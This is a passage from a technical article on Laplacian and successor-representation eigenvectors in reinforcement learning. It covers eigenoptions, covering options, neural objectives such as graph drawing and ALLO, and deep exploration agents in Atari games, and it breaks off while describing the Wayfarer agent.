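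The four-cell maze is small enough to do by hand. Here are the results for its two smoothest eigenoptions:

| Choices available | Mean decisions | Median decisions | From cell 1 to cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four actions only | 13.3 | 12 | 24 |
| Actions and the option to cell 1 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 52 |
| Actions and the options to cells 1 and 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5 |

With a single option, trips to cell 1 get much shorter and the median falls, but every trip to cell 3 or cell 4 gets longer. Trips to cell 4 lengthen the most, because the agent may pick the option partway there and land back in cell 1. Even the trip from cell 3 to neighbouring cell 4 goes from 12 decisions to 35. Adding the second option cancels this effect.

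In all three of their environments, Machado and colleagues found that the first few eigenoptions raised the mean diffusion time and that adding more brought it well below that of the ordinary random walk. In the 2023 experiments, the agent needed 10 eigenoptions in the open room and 12 in the four-room grid before it did better than with no options. The median diffusion time makes the options look better than the mean does, because it isn't affected by the few states that the options make almost impossible to reach.

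The agent doesn't have to learn all of these options separately. The 2023 paper combined eigenoptions with the option keyboard, a technique that adds the internal rewards of several known options and approximates the best option for the sum without further learning. In the open room, the first ten eigenoptions stop in 16 of the 100 states, and their combinations stop in 96. When the combinations could also subtract rewards, four eigenoptions were enough to beat the ordinary random walk in both environments.

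To test whether enough options to arbitrary destinations would work as well as eigenoptions, the 2017 paper built options that go to randomly chosen states of the four-room grid and added them in 24 random sequences. In most sequences, the added options raised the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option to nearly every state. With 64 options, no random set matched the eigenoptions at learning to reach a goal. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors contain useful information about the layout.

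The main learning test used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. The agent explored by choosing among actions and options with equal probability, while Q-learning learned the best policy over single actions. Adding only a few eigenoptions could slow learning, but larger sets generally helped, and 64 gave the best results. The layout may have favored eigenoptions, because the agent started in the bottom left corner with the goal in the top right, and the smoothest eigenoptions lead to far corners. The experiments in the appendix are more convincing because they move the start and the goal around the four-room grid, and 64 eigenoptions still beat single actions alone in almost every case.

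### Are doorways good subgoals?

Earlier researchers had good reason to look for doorways as subgoals. The shortest paths between pairs of states pass through doorways more often than through any other states, so an agent can plan a route with much less searching by using doorways as subgoals.

Machado and colleagues tested whether doorways also help an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. They gave it four options, one per room, each leading to the nearest doorway. These options increased diffusion time in the four-room grid. Any option sends the agent back to a doorway, so it can reach an outer corner only by choosing many single steps in a row. As a result, it keeps changing rooms but explores little of each. In the appendix's learning tests, eigenoptions also did better than doorway options when the goal was far from the doorways, but the difference was smaller when the goal was near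 one.

The agents in these tests used options only to explore, and never learned which options were worth choosing. In *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) let the agent learn the value of each option in each state. After every step, the agent updates the value of every option whose policy would have made the same move, even if it wasn't following that option. They compared 6 exact eigenoptions in a four-room grid, and 24 in a nine-room grid, with options for every bottleneck. In nearly all combinations of start and goal, the agent that learned values for its eigenoptions reached the goal fastest.

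That result could come from better exploration, better use of what the agent found, or both. To separate these effects, Kotamreddy and Machado made the agent explore with single actions only. It still learned option values while exploring, but could use the options only in an evaluation after each episode. Eigenoptions gave better routes early on, but they also kept the agent on roundabout routes for longer. This makes sense because the best route to most goals doesn't pass through a far corner, whereas any route between two rooms must pass through a door.

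The disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore partly about what options are for. *Successor options*, a method Ramesh and colleagues published in 2019, is another example. It groups states with similar SR rows into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a subgoal. Although no step specifically targets doorways, Machado and colleagues report that the method finds them much more often than eigenoptions do. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* lists successor options under faster credit assignment (working out which earlier choices led to a reward) and eigenoptions under exploration.

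None of this makes the eigenvector less useful for seeing the environment's structure in a heatmap, because a heatmap can show a doorway clearly even if the doorway is a poor place to send an exploring agent.

### One eigenvector or many?

Eigenoptions use many eigenvectors at once, whereas *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses only the smoothest non-constant one. Cover time is the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state, and the paper shows that it limits how hard a distant reward can be to find.

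A covering option can start only in the state with the lowest value in the eigenvector and stops only in the state with the highest. A matching option runs the other way. The algorithm adds this shortcut to the network of connections, computes a new eigenvector and repeats. Jinnai and colleagues prove that such an option reduces cover time. Machado and colleagues describe the guarantee a little more cautiously, saying that each round improves an upper bound on cover time.

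Eigenoptions have no such guarantee, but they did better in most of the 2023 paper's comparisons in the four-room grid. When there were only a few options, covering options did less harm than eigenoptions, and a single covering option lowered the median diffusion time. Once there were enough options to beat the ordinary random walk, eigenoptions gave a lower diffusion time than the same number of covering options.

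The two methods differ in how many eigenvectors they use and in where an option is available, so the paper also tested the other two combinations of these choices. Options available almost everywhere were more harmful at first but more helpful later. Taking several eigenvectors from one SR, such as ten, worked better than taking only the leading eigenvector in each of ten successive rounds.

A second comparison used ten tasks with random starts and goals. This time, the agent followed its current estimates for 95% of its decisions and chose at random among actions and options for the rest. With so few random choices, the agent is much less likely to keep returning to the same corner. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they didn't slow it in any of the ten tasks. Surprisingly, covering options gave no improvement in any task, probably because the agent has to be in one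 particular state to use such an option and then happen to choose it.

All these eigenvectors came from the complete floor plan, which is fair for comparing designs. But an agent that already has the complete floor plan has little left to explore. Lintunen and Machado similarly criticize methods that learn from data collected in advance, because these methods assume wide coverage that only good exploration could have produced.

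### Useful options from an unfinished SR

In the paper that extended eigenoptions to the SR, Machado and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has to learn the matrix from experience. The agent moved at random through a rooms gridworld for up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The first eigenvectors were almost perfect after 500 episodes, and the leading eigenvector plotted after 1,000 was close to the exact one.

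After 100 episodes, the agent hadn't seen enough of all the rooms, and the first option didn't lead to the room it should have. Even so, options from the successor representation (SR) learned in those episodes reduced diffusion time considerably. They also sped up Q-learning on tasks with various starts and goals, in results averaged over 24 separately learned SRs with 100 learning runs for each. Better estimates of the SR helped further, mainly when the agent had dozens of options.

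The paper acknowledges that its learning curves leave out the 10,000 steps the agent spent learning the SR. The comparison therefore shows how much the options help once the agent has them. An agent with only one task might do better to spend those steps looking for the goal.

The first option from the 100-episode SR led to parts of the grid where the agent had never been, and the paper suggests that this may be why a bad picture gave good options. The algebra makes this plausible. If the SR table started at zero, any state the agent has never left still has a row of zeros. The eigenvector equation Ψe = λe then forces that state's value in e to be zero whenever λ is nonzero.

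Suppose that every episode in the four-cell maze ends as soon as the agent first enters cell 3. The SR rows for cells 3 and 4 then stay at zero. In the leading eigenvector, cells 1 and 2 have values of the same sign, and cells 3 and 4 have the value 0. If we choose the sign that makes cells 1 and 2 negative, the highest value the agent has encountered is in cell 3, at the edge of the area it has explored. The leading eigenvector of the finished SR would be constant, so the agent would have no increase in value to follow. The leading eigenvector of the unfinished SR shows where the agent has spent its time, which the agent needs in order to go somewhere else, even though it misrepresents the maze.

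### The option discovery cycle

Machado and colleagues built this effect into an algorithm that follows a general scheme they call the representation-driven option discovery cycle. The agent collects experience, learns a representation such as the SR, derives an internal reward from it, learns a policy for that reward and adds the resulting option to its repertoire. The new option takes the agent to new places, so the cycle starts again with better data.

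The covering eigenoptions method adds one option per round. It uses the top eigenvector of the successor representation learned so far and chooses the eigenvector's sign so that its entries sum to a negative number, which points the option away from familiar states. The agent keeps all its old data. It chooses an option at only 5% of its decisions so that long options don't take up most of its time.

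The agent explored the four-room grid in episodes of 100 steps, too few to visit every state in one episode. Each episode started in the top right corner and was one round of the cycle. Over 100 runs, the agent needed an average of 2,301 steps to visit every state at least once, compared with 27,032 for a random walk without options. The slowest run took 5,793 steps, and the slowest random walk took 95,118.

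Unlike diffusion time, these figures count every step inside an option, so they don't favor long options. However, the random walk is a weak baseline. Dabney and colleagues had success in Atari games with a much simpler method than eigenoptions, which picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, without using eigenvectors or any kind of map.

Covering options were designed for repeated rounds of option discovery, but they did badly when the agent had to learn the SR as it went, substantially raising the mean diffusion time. Each option was available in only one state, so the agent rarely used it. The next round's data therefore looked much like the last round's, and the algorithm found similar options again. Eigenoptions did well in the same test.

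The cycle can go wrong in another way when the agent also learns option values, because an overrated option can carry it much farther off course than an overrated action, which lasts only one step. Kotamreddy and Machado tried learning option values with a new option added every 1,000 steps. In the four-room grid, the agent learned slightly faster than with covering eigenoptions. In the nine-room grid, its median run was slightly better, but a few runs went very badly. In one of them, the agent came close to the goal early on but kept missing it, because an option would carry it away before it had taken enough single steps to get there.

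Kotamreddy and Machado also ran the gridworlds with image inputs and neural networks to estimate the values. With exact option policies, learning option values made no difference in the four-room grid and helped slightly in the nine-room one. When networks learned the option policies too, most of that gain disappeared. The learned policies differed from the exact ones only in when they stopped. The rule "stop when no action has a value above 0" is unreliable with a network, because one update can shift the values of many states at once. They ended each option after 10 steps instead, which sometimes left the agent pushing against a wall.

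### Exploration is a loose test of accuracy

In the four-room grid, options that led to random states did far worse than eigenoptions at helping the agent explore, so the agent gains from going to the eigenvectors' peaks in particular. The eigenoptions' success also shows that the slopes lead to the peaks, at least well enough for the agent to follow.

It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the heatmap. In the four-cell maze, the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same option as 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, and so do 100, 3, 2 and 1. The last list has a large drop between cells 1 and 2 that doesn't correspond to anything in the maze. The agent's behavior would not reveal this error, but a person reading the heatmap would look for a doorway there.

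The SR estimated from 100 episodes shows most clearly that inaccurate eigenvectors can still give useful options. Checking whether a plotted eigenvector is accurate requires comparing it with the exact one. The follow-up paper plotted the two side by side, and the plots show the estimates improving between 100 and 500 episodes.

In *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality*, Theophilou and Simsek (2025) deliberately alter the eigenvectors by building the agent's visit counts into the Laplacian. With this method, called NEO, the eigenvectors slope from states the agent has visited often towards states it has seldom seen, and their extreme values fall in the most novel regions. Theophilou and Simsek prove that such a slope exists for eigenvectors with real eigenvalues below certain thresholds, even in environments with one-way connections.

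In a large collection of environments that the agent had to discover as it went, NEO explored better than both eigenoptions and covering options. But two agents in the same environment with different histories would get different eigenvectors from NEO, so its eigenvectors are a less faithful map of the environment. Ranking methods by how well they explore therefore doesn't rank them by how faithful their maps are.

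NEO's early results came from settings where a program can compute the eigenvectors exactly. A NeurIPS 2026 paper extends the method to pixels, with a neural network learning the eigenvectors during play, according to an abstract listed by the Quebec AI institute Mila. The abstract describes the resulting rewards as "directional but locally unreliable", meaning they pointed the agent the right way overall but could be wrong at individual steps. The method needed an added novelty bonus to keep option learning stable.

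## Neural approximations tested against known eigenvectors

Several groups have tested whether neural networks can learn accurate eigenvectors. The network receives coordinates or images from an environment, but not its floor plan. The environment is small enough for a program to compute the eigenvectors separately, so the researchers can check the network's output against them.

### Why large environments need an approximation

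*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) notes that the number of operations needed to compute all the eigenvectors of a matrix grows with the cube of the number of states. A grid of 152 states takes a fraction of a second, but with a million states the matrix has a trillion entries and the computation takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Programs that compute only the first few eigenvectors of a mostly empty matrix can handle more states, but they still need a list of all the states and their connections, which an agent that sees only images doesn't have. If positions and speeds are continuous, the list would be infinite.

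A neural network works without the list. It takes one observation and returns d numbers, one for each eigenvector it should approximate. Colouring every state on the map by one of these outputs shows an eigenfunction estimate, the network's version of one eigenvector. The network also returns numbers for states that weren't in its training data, though they aren't guaranteed to be right.

### The graph drawing objective

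Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, trained such networks with the graph drawing objective, a loss that originally served to lay out the dots of a graph on a page. The agent moves at random, and each training example is a pair of successive states s and s′. For outputs f₁ to f_d the loss is

G = ½ E[(f₁(s) − f₁(s′))² + … + (f_d(s) − f_d(s′))²]

where E is the average over the agent's experience. This is the roughness that the Laplacian measures, estimated from sampled steps instead of a complete list of connections.

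On its own, the loss would be zero for a network that gives every state the same numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore require the average of fⱼ(s)fₖ(s) to be 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. Each output then has a fixed overall size, and no two outputs overlap. A network can't easily satisfy this exactly, so they add a penalty for violations:

b Σ (E[fⱼ(s)fₖ(s)] − δⱼₖ)², over all pairs j, k

Here δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The loss pulls the outputs for successive states together, while the penalty pushes those for unrelated states apart.

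The test environment was a four-room grid with 152 states. The network received either the state's index, its coordinates or a 15-by-15-pixel image. The lowest possible value of G is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues, so Wu and colleagues scored the network by how far G exceeded that minimum after they corrected any overlap between the network's outputs. The network came closer to the minimum than the two methods that Machado and colleagues published in 2017, for all three kinds of input.

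### Equal loss, different pictures

That score can't tell the true eigenvectors from certain mixtures of them. In the four-cell maze, take the second and third eigenvectors, add them and divide by √2, then subtract them and divide by √2:

| Cell | Second eigenvector | Third eigenvector | Sum / √2 | Difference / √2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0.54 |
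| 3 | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.65 | 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.82 |

This is a rotation, so the two new lists have the same length as the old ones and don't overlap, which meets the requirements. Measured with I − P, the eigenvectors have roughness 0.146 and 0.5, and the mixtures have 0.323 each, so both pairs total 0.646. Training can end at either pair or at any of infinitely many other rotations, and it can also mix in the constant eigenvector.

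The rotation does not affect value estimates. With a reward in cell 4, the true values are 1.03, 1.49, 2.60 and 4.88. The best approximation from a constant and the two eigenvectors is 1.11, 1.28, 2.81 and 4.80, with weights of −2.82 and 0.91 on the eigenvectors. Replacing the eigenvectors with the two mixtures gives the same approximation, with weights of −1.35 and −2.64.

A rotation also preserves the distance between two states when all the outputs count equally. Wu and colleagues used this distance to reward an agent for getting closer to a goal. In mazes where walls made straight-line distance misleading, combining this reward with the ordinary reward for reaching the goal led to much faster learning than the alternatives.

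But a single output can be misleading. The first mixture drops by 0.98 between cells 1 and 2 and changes by less than half as much at the other two steps, as if there were a door next to cell 1. The true second eigenvector changes most between cells 2 and 3. The second mixture peaks at cell 2, so an eigenoption based on it would stop partway along the path instead of at an end.

### Breaking the tie with unequal weights

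Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, gave each output a different weight. If uᵢ lists the values of output i on all states, the generalised objective is

Σ cᵢ uᵢᵀLuᵢ, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0

under the same requirements as before. Their usual weights were d, d − 1 and so on down to 1. For the maze with three outputs, the weights are 3 for the constant one, 2 for the next and 1 for the last. The true eigenvectors then cost 2 × 0.146 + 0.5 = 0.793, and the mixtures cost 2 × 0.323 + 0.323 = 0.970. The total is lowest when the smoothest patterns carry the largest weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors are the only best solution, apart from their signs, if the first d eigenvalues all differ and the outputs are combinations of the first d eigenvectors.

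They scored each output by its cosine similarity with the matching eigenvector. This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and they ignored its sign. These are the averages over ten outputs and three runs:

| Environment | Input | Graph drawing | Generalised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridRoom | Coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| GridRoom | Images | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze | Coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
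| GridMaze | Images | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom | Coordinates | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze | Coordinates | 0.255 | 0.779 |

The last two environments have continuous positions, so even their answer key is a numerical approximation.

The very low scores for plain graph drawing are about what a correct solution to its loss would get. Ten perfect eigenvectors, rotated at random, have an expected score of 0.26, while ten random patterns on a 300-state grid would score about 0.05. The network had probably learned the right space but with arbitrary axes, which would explain why different runs produced different pictures.

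The choice of axes affected how far the options moved the agent. In GridRoom, which has 16 rooms, the options from plain graph drawing were all similarly short, and the agent typically needed many steps to get between distant rooms. The generalised version produced both long and short options, and the agent reached distant rooms in about as many steps as nearby ones.

### ALLO and the eigenvalues

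The uniqueness proof assumes that the outputs meet the requirements exactly. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) point out in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* that the outputs of a network trained with a penalty don't. Suppose an output is a multiple of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and its squared length is n, which should be 1. Its loss is λn + b(n − 1)², which is lowest at n = 1 − λ/(2b). With λ = 0.5 and b = 2, n settles at 0.875. The penalty has zero slope at n = 1, so it can't offset the λn term there, which favours a smaller n. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't exactly enforce the requirement that outputs don't overlap, and training can again settle on a rotation of the eigenvectors.

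A larger b reduces this error, but very large values make the networks train badly, and the best value differs between environments. Earlier researchers chose b by comparing the networks' outputs with the true eigenvectors, which is impossible in an environment where those eigenvectors are unknown.

Gomez and colleagues' alternative is the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective, or ALLO:

max over β, min over u: Σ uᵢᵀLuᵢ + Σ βⱼₖ(uⱼᵀsg(uₖ) − δⱼₖ) + b Σ (uⱼᵀsg(uₖ) − δⱼₖ)²

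The last two sums run over all pairs with k ≤ j. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. Training therefore adjusts output 2 to avoid overlapping with output 1, but doesn't adjust output 1 to avoid output 2. The first output becomes the smoothest possible pattern, the second becomes the smoothest one that doesn't overlap with the first, and so on, which gives the eigenvectors in order.

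The β's are extra numbers that training adjusts to increase the loss while it adjusts the network to reduce it. If an output is too short, its β keeps falling until it cancels the pull towards zero. The output then has the right length, and its β equals −2λ, so ALLO also produces the eigenvalue. Gomez and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only stable resting point if b is above 2 and no eigenvalue repeats. As a sanity check, they shuffled the outputs every 20,000 training steps, and the network recovered the right order each time.

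The main experiment used 12 grids for each kind of input, a uniform random policy, random starting states and a million transitions. The network had 11 outputs, and nearly all averages come from 60 runs. Gomez and colleagues picked the settings on three grids and then kept them for all the others. Four of the grids show the range of results:

| Grid | ALLO, coordinates | Generalised, coordinates | ALLO, pixels | Generalised, pixels |
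| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridMaze-7 | 0.9996 | 0.296 | 0.9997 | 0.302 |
| GridRoom-16 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.784 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.991 | 0.801 | 0.620 | 0.581 |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.841 |

ALLO scored above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 grids when given coordinates as input. The generalised objective failed badly in the two smallest mazes, so size alone doesn't explain its failures.

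Images were harder, and by Gomez and colleagues' count ALLO found the true eigenvectors in only half of the grids. The 0.620 for GridMaze-32 averages runs that varied widely. The researchers report that in the weaker grids some runs recovered the eigenvectors and others collapsed to a constant output. They suspect the training settings, which they carried over from the coordinate experiments without retuning. That is plausible, but someone working in a new environment would have the same problem.

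### When a low score is unfair and a high one is generous

GridRoomSym-4 is the only grid where ALLO fell short with both kinds of input. Its second and third eigenvalues are both 0.0540, and four more lie between 0.4502 and 0.4512. Any linear combination of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, so a score based on one particular combination penalises other correct answers.

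Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because GridRoom-1 also has several pairs of equal eigenvalues and ALLO scored 0.991 there. The scoring probably accounted for exact ties but not for near ties, where a tiny error is enough to rotate the outputs.

Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025) reran the coordinate tests in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, explicitly allowing for exact ties. They compared ALLO with a loss from 1990s computational chemistry that needs no tuned penalty, and the two performed about equally well. The hard cases were GridMaze-26, GridMaze-32, GridRoom-32 and GridRoom-64, whose leading eigenvalues are very close together. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a low cosine similarity doesn't necessarily mean learning failed. However, Gomez and colleagues had scored above 0.99 on all four, so close eigenvalues make the eigenvectors hard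 but not impossible to separate.

A reader can use ALLO's eigenvalue estimates to spot a tie without knowing the true eigenvalues. For the tied pair in GridRoomSym-4, it estimated 0.0429 and 0.0434. Both are about 20% too low, but they are close enough to each other that a reader would know to treat the two eigenvectors as a group. Most of the other estimates were also too low, by more than a quarter for the second eigenvalue of GridMaze-7, while the smallest ones were too high. The estimates are still accurate enough to show where the large gaps between eigenvalues are.

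A high cosine similarity can also hide a local error. Suppose a grid has 1,000 states whose values are all about equally far from zero, and the network gets 980 of them exactly right but outputs zero for the other 20. The cosine similarity is still 0.99. If those 20 states surround a doorway, the picture is wrong where a reader would look. The scores are therefore better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single detail.

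*DROGO* (2026) reports similar success with the default representation, a related matrix that also accounts for the rewards along the agent's path. In four gridworlds, networks given indices, coordinates or pixels reached a similarity close to 1, measured on the logarithms of the values. The networks learned only the leading eigenvector, so the result could not be a rotated mixture of several eigenvectors.

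### A bound on the error in values

Cosine similarity is the right test for pictures but too strict for value estimation, which only needs the right space. In their 2026 paper, Giorgi and colleagues bound the value error for a network trained with graph drawing. They don't discount rewards but measure them relative to their long-run average. If v is the true value function and the network has k outputs, the error is at most

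‖r̄‖ √(1/(λ₂λₖ₊₁)) + ‖v‖ √(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ))

The double bars denote the typical size of a list of numbers, with more weight on states the agent visits more often. In the first term, r̄ is the reward in each state minus the average reward. This term bounds the truncation error, which comes from keeping only k eigenvectors and remains even if they are exact. It falls as k grows and rises as λ₂ shrinks, so the bound is looser in an environment with a tight bottleneck.

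The second term covers estimation error, which comes from learning the eigenvectors instead of computing them. Its ε is the score Wu and colleagues used, the amount by which the network's loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Like the bound on the eigenvectors themselves, this term grows without limit as the eigengap λₖ₊₁ − λₖ closes. In the two-room building, the third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues are all 1, so the bound gives a guarantee for a network with two outputs but not for one with three. Rotating the outputs changes neither term.

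The role of λ₂ leads to an apparent conflict. A small λ₂ comes with a clear first picture, in which two nearly flat regions meet at a steep step. The same small λ₂ weakens the guarantee on values. Working out the two-room example shows what is going on. Put a reward of 1 in state 6, keep two eigenvectors, and compare the ordinary door with a stiff one that opens on only one try in ten:

| | Ordinary door | Stiff door |
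| --- | --- | --- |
| Second eigenvector, left room | 1, 1, 0.56 | 1, 1, 0.94 |
| λ₂ | 0.146 | 0.021 |
| Eigengap λ₃ − λ₂ | 0.854 | 0.979 |
| Typical size of the values, ‖v‖ | 1.34 | 8.01 |
| Truncation term of the bound | 0.97 | 2.56 |
| Actual error with exact eigenvectors | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Estimation term if ε = 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.15 |

The stiff door makes the truncation term 2.6 times as large, but the actual truncation error hardly changes. This is because, for a random walk with symmetric connections, the component of v along each eigenvector is the corresponding component of r̄ divided by the eigenvalue. Dropping everything after the first k eigenvectors therefore causes an error of at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which doesn't depend on λ₂. A bottleneck adds little truncation error if the network keeps the eigenvector that describes it. If an environment has more bottlenecks than the network has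 outputs, λₖ₊₁ is also small and the truncation error can be large. Giorgi and colleagues' formula is looser because it also covers one-way transitions and policies that favour some actions.

The estimation term reflects how mistakes in the learned eigenvector affect value. When the door between two rooms is hard to get through, an agent in the wrong room loses a lot of reward, so the values in the two rooms are far apart. A small mistake in the eigenvector then produces a large mistake in value, even though the eigengap is slightly wider. Because the agent rarely changes rooms, the eigenvector gives a clearer picture of them, but the possible error in value is also larger.

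In the grids where Giorgi and colleagues added random walls, the value error with 20 eigenvectors rose as λ₂ fell, both for exact eigenvectors and for graph drawing. This is consistent with the bound but doesn't isolate the effect of λ₂. In a symmetric random walk, removing a connection can't raise any eigenvalue, so the walls would tend to lower λ₂₁ too, and that alone could increase the truncation error. The bound also doesn't cover how much experience a network needs to reach a given ε.

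### Environments without an answer key

These experiments show that a network can learn accurate eigenvectors from coordinates or pixels, and that whether it does depends on the loss function. This is good evidence that ALLO would also work under similar conditions in an environment whose eigenvectors are unknown, although two of those conditions are hard to meet.

The first is the amount of data per state. The largest grids in Gomez and colleagues' tests had at most 1,681 states (41 by 41 tiles), so a million transitions meant about 600 visits to each state on average. With that much data, a network could come close to memorising the correct values. In a video game, most screens may appear only once, and the network has to give sensible values to screens it has never seen, which the grid tests barely test.

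The second is where the data comes from. In nearly all of these tests, the agent could start anywhere. Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, studied an agent that keeps returning to one starting state. A random walk then collects most of its data near the start, with exponentially less farther away. The learned representation gets worse because the loss averages over the agent's experience, and errors in distant rooms barely affect that average.

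They addressed this with a version of the option discovery cycle, in which skills carry the agent to the edge of the area it knows. In their experiments, this largely restored the quality that graph drawing achieves with random starts. But they also replaced the penalty that keeps the outputs from overlapping, so the outputs no longer estimate individual eigenvectors.

The tests also kept the policy fixed and random, whereas an agent that learns a task changes its policy as it goes.

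A researcher can still run some checks when the true eigenvectors are unknown. A collapsed output is easy to spot because it has the same value everywhere. Training several networks and comparing their outputs, as Wang and colleagues did, reveals arbitrary rotations. But if all the networks learn from the same data, their outputs can match and still be wrong about a part of the environment that the agent rarely visited.

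## Deep agents that play from pixels

Nobody can compute the exact eigenvectors of a video game, so researchers can't score a network's outputs against them. They can still look at where the options take the agent, how many points it earns, and which pixels affect the outputs. Some of this evidence is about whether the outputs are useful, meaning they help an agent explore, learn or plan, and some is about whether they are readable, meaning a person would learn something true about the game by looking at them. The rooms gridworld already showed that outputs can be useful without being readable, since the first option from the SR learned from 100 episodes led to the wrong place, but the SR's options still helped.

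Many of the studies use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms. The player has to collect keys and open doors, and dies easily. The score stays at zero until the player reaches the first key, which takes about 70 correct decisions, so an agent that explores by occasional random moves rarely earns a point.

### Successor features from images

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to propose estimating the SR with a neural network. Their network turns a screen into a list of features and estimates the successor features from them. Another branch reconstructs the screen from the features, which forces them to preserve what the screen shows.

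One method for finding bottlenecks lets the agent move at random and records the successor features of many states. It then scores the similarity of every pair of states and applies a normalised cut, a standard technique that uses the Laplacian of the similarity table to split the states into weakly linked groups. States at the edge of the split are candidate subgoals. The method repeats this on random samples of states and keeps the candidates that lie on the cut most often.

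In a four-room map built in the shooting game Doom, most of the candidate subgoals were at the entrances to the rooms. The method also divided a small grid maze into sensible regions. Both environments have a floor plan, so anyone can check whether a candidate is at a doorway. Kulkarni and colleagues call the candidates "often quite noisy" and blame the random policy. The agent never used the subgoals, so the experiment gives some evidence that they are readable but doesn't show whether they are useful.

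In the paper that based eigenoptions on the SR, Machado and colleagues collected 500,000 samples from each of four Atari games with a uniform random policy. Their network learned to predict the next screen from the current screen and action, and also to predict the successor features of its own internal features. The second task has a useless solution, because a network whose features are all zero predicts their future sums perfectly. The next-screen task discourages that solution.

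After training, the agent played at random for another 50,000 steps. The researchers stacked the predicted successor features into a matrix with a row for each step and a column for each feature, and took their eigenvectors from that. (The matrix isn't square, so these must be what mathematicians call right singular vectors.)

Such an eigenvector e has one number per feature, rather than one per state as in a gridworld. The value of screen s is the weighted sum e·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the screen's features, and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is e·(φ(s′) − φ(s)). In a symmetric gridworld where every state has its own feature and the agent visits all states equally often, this method gives the usual SR eigenvectors. With fewer features than states, the result depends on what the features can represent.

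The four-cell maze shows how much this can matter. Suppose the only features are the cell's row and column. The first step of the path goes down from cell 1 and the last goes up to cell 4, so they change the row by opposite amounts. Whatever e is, if one of these steps earns a reward, the other earns an equal penalty. So no eigenpurpose built from these features can reward the agent at every step from one end of the path to the other, although the true second eigenvector does.

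A learned network has far richer features than a row and a column, but nobody knows whether they are rich enough. The paper's Atari figures show where the player's character went while following an option, rather than colouring the states of the game. The images are darker in the places the character visited more.

To save computation, Machado and colleagues used one-step lookahead instead of fully training the options. At each step, the agent tried every action in the game's emulator and took the one with the highest immediate eigenpurpose. In Bank Heist, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, this produced options that went to a corner or another distinctive place and stayed there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the destinations matched subgoals that other researchers consider good, although the key wasn't among them. The method was ineffective in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across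 a busy road. Machado and colleagues suggest it failed because avoiding a car may require planning more than one step ahead.

If a character settles in one place, e·φ has a peak there, at least compared with the screens one step away. The figures don't show the slopes elsewhere. They also show only some of the options that looked meaningful, and a later paper, *Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Covering Options* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2020), points out that an expert had to filter out the others. So the study shows that some directions in feature space lead to sensible places, but not how many do. It reports no game scores.

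### From one output to several

Jinnai and colleagues avoided the need for an expert by learning only one output, the smoothest non-constant one. This also prevents rotated mixtures, because the constant output is fixed in advance and there is no other output to mix with.

An agent in a large environment would almost never reach the single end state of an ordinary covering option, so a deep covering option ends anywhere in the region where the network's output is lowest. This region is the lowest 4% of sampled values in Atari, 10% in simulated control tasks and 30% in a pinball simulation. In the pinball and control tasks, the options improved the score most where simple exploration failed. For three Atari games, the paper only plots where the character was when each option ended.

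The regions where these options end tend to be large and hard to describe. Jinnai and colleagues conclude that interpretable options don't necessarily reduce cover time efficiently.

In *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (Klissarov and Machado, 2023), the agent learns several outputs while it plays. To explore, it picks one of the resulting options at random and follows it for a while. It never learns which options are worth choosing, but it still reached a score of 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge.

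Their paper also comes closest to a gridworld heatmap for a game. It colours the character's positions in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and positions in a four-room 3D maze, by the value of an output. Position is nearly the whole state in the maze, but in Montezuma's Revenge the character can stand in the same spot with or without the key and with the rolling skull on either side, so a picture of positions leaves out much of what the eigenvector describes.

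According to the abstract that Mila lists, the pixel version of NEO clearly outperformed an earlier scalable method with Laplacian options on sparse-reward benchmarks, even though its learned eigenvector rewards were unreliable at individual steps.

### How Wayfarer works

The most complete agent of this kind is Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026. It starts with random play and then runs the option discovery cycle on raw Atari screens. Three neural networks learn at the same time from the same stored experience:

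- The representation network has six outputs, which it trains with the ALLO objective to approximate the six smoothest eigenvectors.
- The skill network learns ten options. The first output should be constant, so the agent ignores it. Each of the other five gives one option that raises the output's value and one that lowers it.
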